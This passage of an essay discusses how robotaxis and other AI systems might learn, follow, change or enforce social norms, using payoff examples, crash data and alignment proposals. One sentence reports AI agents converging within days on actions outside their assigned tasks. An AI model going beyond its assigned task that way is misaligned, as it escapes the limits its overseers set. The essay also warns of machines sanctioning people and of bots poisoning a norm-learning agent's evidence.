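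Suppose a pedestrian values crossing at once at 1, waiting at 0 and a collision at −99. She should step out only if the probability that the car will yield is at least 0.99. She therefore waits if human drivers yield 95 per cent of the time but crosses if automated cars always yield, even though the two kinds of driver behave almost identically.

A pedestrian also has to be able to tell automated cars from human-driven ones. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* attributes this condition to Millard-Ball. If she can't, automated cars would have to make up 80 per cent of the traffic before the average car yielded 99 per cent of the time. But today's robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors, so people can usually recognise them.

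Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix in gridlock by 2050. So far, pedestrians don't seem to have enough power over these cars to cause that. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that the columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk near his home. This is one man's experience, but it would give other pedestrians reason to hesitate before crossing in front of a Waymo.

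Drivers at four-way stops had better reason to be confident, since the old Waymos always let them go first. A car can discourage drivers from pushing in without driving dangerously. Suppose a driver who pushes in gains 1 if the Waymo gives way and loses 9 if it doesn't, because both cars brake hard and block the junction. Pushing in is then worthwhile only if the Waymo gives way at least 90 per cent of the time. If the Waymo goes whenever it has priority, most drivers will learn to wait. But it will still brake for anyone who pushes in anyway, and a driver who knows this can exploit it. Human drivers brake too, but nobody can be sure how soon they will do it.

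No company should make pedestrians unsure whether its cars will stop for them. If pedestrians take advantage of cars that reliably stop, the remedy has to be something else, such as more crossing signals. Cities might also decide to accept this behavior. Millard-Ball has said that he likes automated vehicles to the extent that they nudge cities toward being safe places to walk.

### How people drive around automated cars

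Waymo also wants assertive cars because they blend in and are more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Other drivers can misjudge a car that doesn't drive as a person would. The policy brief *The Missing Link in Automated Vehicle Safety* warns that a car that brakes much earlier or later than people do may leave nearby drivers in "dilemma zones", where they can't stop safely.

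Lott (2026), in *AVs Drive More Safely*, summarises a paper by Yueying Chu, Peng Liu and two colleagues on how people drive near automated cars. Automated cars followed other vehicles more safely and smoothly than people did. But human drivers left less room behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one, and they were more likely to cut into the long gap it left in front. The researchers' best explanation for the tailgating was that automated cars hold a steady speed, which makes people comfortable following closely. If that is right, the tailgaters correctly understood how the car would behave, and their response offset some of the safety it provided.

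Frequent rear-end crashes don't necessarily show that a driverless car's caution surprises other drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a red light in 24 of those 48, where any driver should expect a car to stop. It was yielding to someone in only six.

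A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Lott also reports, explains why the proportion is so high. Compared with human drivers on the same roads, Waymos hit the car in front 91 per cent less often and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. Every rear-end crash involves one car in front and one behind, so human drivers are in each position about equally often. For Waymos, the ratio of being hit from behind to hitting the car in front is 60 to 9, so about 87 per cent of their rear-end crashes would be hits from behind, even though such hits are rarer for them than for human drivers.

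Caution did contribute to some crashes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it wasn't equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got past, but a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

### Whose norms count

Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, told Bindley that she is now happy to take one downtown, although it sometimes goes closer to other cars than a human driver would. Marc Schreiber, who had just walked past the front of a Waymo when it accelerated, preferred the cars when they followed traffic laws strictly. Passengers and pedestrians use the same streets, so a decision to follow "local norms" doesn't settle whose preferences the car should satisfy. Of the two, only Jeffries is a source of income for Waymo, which is a good reason for someone other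 than the company to have a say in that choice.

Norms also differ by role. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that the same act may suit a judge but not a litigant. At a fire, firefighters' expectations matter most, and robotaxis have often failed to meet them. San Francisco's fire chief had documented 55 cases of interference by the time the state allowed robotaxis to operate throughout the city around the clock in 2023, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, wrote to the operators after documenting driverless cars blocking ambulances, entering active emergency scenes and failing to respond to flares and traffic cones, according to Stumpf's *'Public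 Trust Is Earned'*.

A self-driving car that learns from ordinary traffic encounters very few fires, so it has few chances to learn what firefighters expect. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated orchard, a cleaner's duties died out for a similar reason: newcomers had only one other cleaner to learn from. Developers probably have to teach cars firefighters' expectations deliberately, with the fire service's help.

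### How sure the car has to be

Suppose someone in a reflective jacket waves a robotaxi through a red light. Let *P* be the probability that he is really directing traffic. If he is and the car ignores him, it blocks a junction that he is trying to clear, at a cost of 5. If he isn't and the car obeys, it risks a crash, at an average cost of 45. Obeying is at least as good when

45 × (1 − *P*) ≤ 5 × *P*, which means *P* ≥ 0.9.

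The car may also be able to ask a remote operator, with the delay counting as a loss of 1. It should then obey the man only if *P* is above about 0.98, ignore him if *P* is below 0.2, and otherwise ask the operator.

This policy can fail when many cars follow it at once, even though it looks sensible. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and Waymos stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked at once that requests backed up and cars had to wait for answers.

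In the example, asking is never the best choice if it costs more than 4.5. That is the expected cost of either obeying or ignoring the man when *P* is 0.9, where the car gains most from help. When hundreds of cars are in the queue, each might do better to rely on its own judgement. The cost of asking therefore has to reflect how many other cars are likely to ask.

Some directions are also hard to recognise. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes two police cars weaving across a freeway to slow the traffic behind them, which Californian drivers understand as an order not to pass. A Waymo tried to pass until the police blocked it. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes that manufacturers list such situations and demonstrate what their cars do as the system's confidence drops. It also proposes limiting what remote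 operators can authorise and requiring a log of their actions. NHTSA is preparing the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, which could include tests like these.

### When other people stop complying

If everyone else began driving on the left, a self-driving car would have to do so too. What it should do if everyone else stopped obeying stop signs is less clear. Suppose ten people regularly drive through a quiet junction. The first always rolls through the stop sign. The second does so if at least one other person does, the third if at least two others do, and so on up to the tenth, who does so only if the other nine do. All ten end up rolling through.

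If a robotaxi that always stops replaces the third driver, the first two drivers still roll through. The fourth would need to see three others do it and sees only two, so she stops, and so do the remaining six. A robotaxi that copied the people around it would have rolled through, and so would the seven drivers after it. This result depends on the exact thresholds. If each of those seven needed to see one fewer person roll through, they would all do so even if the robotaxi stopped.

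Persistent compliance can also sustain a rule that no longer serves a purpose. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, give the example of a vaccination requirement that outlasts the pandemic. They distinguish this from a strict mask rule that most passengers ignore. Counting violations alone doesn't show whether a useful norm is decaying or people have rightly dropped an obsolete one. It would help to know what people think others should do. If passengers go without masks but still want everybody else to wear one, a machine has good reason to keep following the rule. Ajmeri and colleagues call for measures of this kind, including ones that distinguish people who comply out of conviction from those who fear sanctions, but they propose a research programme and haven't carried it out.

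### Whether machines should sanction people

The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who also worked on the model of silly rules, thinks researchers focus too much on compliance and too little on punishment. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argued that punishment sustains a system of norms, so an agent that joins a group should watch what its members punish. People punish violations partly because others may punish them if they don't. An agent that fully took part in such a system would therefore punish violations itself, as well as notice when others do.

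An AI system can notice sanctions with little risk. If drivers often honk at a robotaxi, for example, it is probably breaking a norm. Imposing sanctions is riskier, because an AI system has less reason to hold back than a person does. A person who tells off a queue-jumper risks an argument, while a robotaxi could film and report every driver who breaks a rule, at little risk to itself and almost no cost to the company.

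But the burden of punishing also limits how much harm mistaken punishers can do. Suppose a fleet of automated vehicles observes a million manoeuvres a day, of which 2,000 are violations. If it detects every violation but also wrongly flags one lawful manoeuvre in a thousand, about 1,000 of its roughly 3,000 daily accusations will be false. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao's experiments suggest that people may behave worse when they think a punishment is unjustified. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes implicit social scoring among the patterns that could emerge when AI agents interact in the welfare system. It seems wiser for machines to report serious dangers to people who can check the reports and do any punishing themselves.

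Sanctions also need to reach whoever can change the machine's behaviour. When Bindley wrote in December 2025, Californian police couldn't cite a driverless car, though a new law was about to change that. The officers in San Bruno got an apology from a remote operator. A fine that leads Waymo to fix its software improves the driving of every Waymo, whereas a fine that stops a person from making illegal U-turns improves only that person's driving.

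### Many copies of one driver

An uncorrected software fault can also affect many vehicles. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 cases that school year of Waymos illegally passing a stopped school bus. FreightWaves reports that five of them happened after the company said it had updated the software to fix the problem. In Wuhan, China, a single malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

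If each of 100 human drivers independently has a 2 per cent chance of freezing in an emergency, about two will freeze, and the others can drive round them. If 100 self-driving cars share a fault that makes them freeze in 2 per cent of emergencies, usually none of them freezes, but one time in 50 they all do. The average number of frozen cars is the same in both cases, so a safety record that reports only the average wouldn't show the difference.

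Copies of the same system can also get in each other's way, as when some Waymos blocked others during the San Francisco power cut. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order. That is difficult for software that treats each car as independent. Cars from different companies may do no better. In October 2026, a Waymo and a Zoox came face to face on a narrow Austin street with parked cars on both sides, while a Tesla Cybercab sat stuck behind a parked car. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* describes the Zoox backing up until a vehicle behind blocked it, while the Waymo kept edging forward although there seemed to be space to pass.

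Human drivers settle such meetings by local custom, and a large enough fleet could change the custom. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a city has narrow, hilly streets where drivers going downhill normally go first, though the opposite rule would work just as well. Each driver does whatever was most common in their last three meetings. The earlier example of two names for a face used the same rule, and there a committed minority of more than one ninth was enough to convert everyone else. Now suppose a company programs its robotaxis always to let the vehicle going uphill go first.

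The city has 100,000 private cars, each on the road for one hour a day, and 1,050 robotaxis, each on the road for twelve. The robotaxis are about 1 per cent of the city's vehicles but account for 12,600 of the 112,600 hours of driving, or 11.2 per cent of the traffic. That is just over the one ninth needed to reverse the custom, so changing a single line in a software update would be enough. Without robotaxis, more than 11,000 drivers would have to commit themselves to the new rule.

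If this fails, the most likely reason is that people recognise robotaxis. Drivers could learn that robotaxis going uphill don't give way, and still give way themselves to human drivers coming downhill. Longer memories would also protect the old custom. If drivers went by their last eleven meetings, the fleet would need about 2,600 cars to replace it. A rival company might also program its cars to follow the old rule, or the city might put up signs.

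Real fleets were well short of this in late 2025. Jacobs, in *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start*, put Waymo's fleet at roughly 200 cars in Austin and more than 2,500 in all. In the imaginary city, 200 cars would be 2.3 per cent of the traffic. But the same reasoning applies to a language model that helps millions of people write emails or settle disputes. Its users can't always recognise its influence on the messages they receive, and its developer may change a custom without meaning to.

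### Preferences, principles and laws

Many AI developers start from preferences instead of norms. They ask people which of two answers is better and train the system to give the kind of answer people prefer. In Stuart Russell's more ambitious version, a machine tries to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. This approach has well-developed mathematics and gives a reason to abandon a norm that no longer benefits anyone. But it doesn't settle how to weigh Jeffries's convenience against Schreiber's peace of mind.

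Zhi-Xuan, who co-developed the orchard agents, has proposed a contractualist alternative to adding up everyone's preferences. An AI system would follow norms for its particular role that the people affected could justify to each other. A robotaxi, a tutor and a trading program would follow different norms. If a norm was ambiguous, the system would consider several interpretations and often ask people before acting.

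Critics have asked how people would agree on these norms. If unanimity were required, almost nothing would pass, and under majority rule 60 per cent of the public could exploit the other 40. Zhi-Xuan answers that the standard is what people would accept after fair deliberation, and that machines should propose changes to norms but not impose them. This standard rules out crude majority rule in principle, but it leaves a lot to be settled about who deliberates and when they have finished.

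Designers can also give the system a fixed set of written principles, often called a constitution. Hadfield objects that a phrase like "due process" means little without courts to decide what it requires. In her example, someone trains an image generator not to depict only white men, and it produces historically absurd pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would have known better or asked what the client wanted.

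She wants developers to build "normative competence", the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts. She argues that a person could do this almost anywhere without a list of the local rules. She also thinks AI agents will need digital institutions, authoritative sources that everyone expects everyone else to consult. For example, a city might publish a ruling on when a robotaxi may cross a double yellow line, so that Waymo wouldn't have to decide for itself. Her laboratory is testing whether agents do better when they attend specifically to punishment and to such institutions. The language models in NormGym learned little from watching others receive sanctions, which suggests that normative competence is still some way off.

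A great advantage of fixed principles is that they still hold when everyone nearby is behaving badly. Some of the AI agents that Flint and colleagues mention converged within days on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. A new agent that was good at reading the group's norms would have had good evidence that joining in was normal. Normative competence is therefore dangerous without some limits that the group can't change.

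Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed in 2025 that law could provide such limits. They want developers to build AI agents that obey the law even when their users tell them not to. Legislatures can amend law and courts can interpret it, so it has the institutions that Hadfield finds missing from constitutions. But law works better as a minimum than as a complete guide to behaviour, because it has no rule for who should back up in a narrow street, and two traffic laws can conflict, as they do for Ludwick's delivery truck.

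Leibo and colleagues question whether people follow norms because of payoffs, as most of the calculations in this section assume. In their theory, people act on their answer to the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", which they reach by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. People apply explicit norms, such as laws, by conscious reasoning, and follow implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone, by habit, without being able to state them.

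They argue that this explains the same facts more simply, because nobody has to specify the payoffs. The complaint is fair, since the −99 in the crosswalk example was invented. But a theory with payoffs yields predictions that could turn out false, for instance that pedestrians will wait if cars yield 95 per cent of the time and walk if they always do. A theory that can redescribe any effect of incentives as a learned pattern is harder to test. The pattern theory is more useful for explaining why robotaxis cause confusion. People have had only a few years to learn how these cars behave in a given situation, and in San Francisco that behavior changed while they were learning it.

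### Unjust norms and unreliable evidence

The most serious objection to norm-following AI is that norms can be unjust. An AI adviser in Riyadh that inferred norms from behaviour might have advised women not to apply for jobs, because few young married men there had a wife working outside the home. If it had used private opinions instead, it would have found that most of these men approved of women working. Advice based on behaviour would also reinforce the mistake, because people who heard it would take it as further evidence that their neighbours disapproved.

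When a norm survives because people misjudge each other's opinions, an AI system should be designed to ask people what they really think rather than infer the norm from their behaviour. Asking doesn't help when most people sincerely support an injustice. If 80 villagers out of 100 want to keep the other 20 away from the well, neither the majority's behaviour nor its opinions give the system a reason to object. It needs a principle from outside the village, but using one invites the complaint that a distant company is imposing its values on people who never chose them.

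This complaint is much stronger against some actions than others. A machine can refuse to guard the well without campaigning against the people who control it. It can also tell anyone who asks what the villagers privately think. Refusing to take part seems justified whenever a norm seriously harms people who have no say in it, but the villagers should decide whether to organise resistance. Ajmeri and colleagues accept that rebellion and disobedience can be desirable in a system that works well, so a designer shouldn't treat every violation as a fault to correct.

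People could also manipulate a machine that learns norms by watching. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent would become more than 95 per cent confident of a rule after seeing ten apples left on the tree, so ten accomplices or bots could teach it a rule that nobody follows. A partial remedy is to count evidence from a common source only once. Ten passers-by acting on one person's instructions would then raise the agent's confidence from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Ten cars running the same software should likewise count as one driver. However, it is difficult to find out who is working together.

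Existing norms may also not cover a new situation. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. Fixed rules have the same problem, sometimes with worse results. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, another company. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, followed its instruction to pull over after a collision, and dragged her 20 feet. A human driver would have known that the rule didn't apply with someone under the car. Normative competence might help a machine recognize such exceptions, but only if it also perceives the facts that make them exceptions.

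Finally, AI systems may change the norms they are supposed to follow. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars repeatedly measures how often all traffic, including its own cars, rolls through stop signs, and tries to match that rate but overshoots by 2 percentage points each time. If the fleet makes up 20 per cent of traffic, its rate ends up 2.5 points above that of human drivers. If it makes up 80 per cent, its rate ends up 10 points above theirs, because it is mostly copying itself. Excluding its own cars from the data would keep the error at 2 points, but only as long as people don't imitate the cars. If they do, the fleet can no longer measure a human habit that is independent of its own behaviour.

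Ajmeri and colleagues warn that norms can become irrelevant if they adapt too slowly, and that people may fail to coordinate if norms change too fast. A software update can change overnight how thousands of cars behave, but the people around them have to learn the new behaviour one encounter at a time. When a Waymo car began to accelerate just after Schreiber had walked in front of it, he guessed that the company had made its cars more aggressive. A company could announce such a change and its date in advance, as the Swedish government did before traffic switched to the right in 1967.
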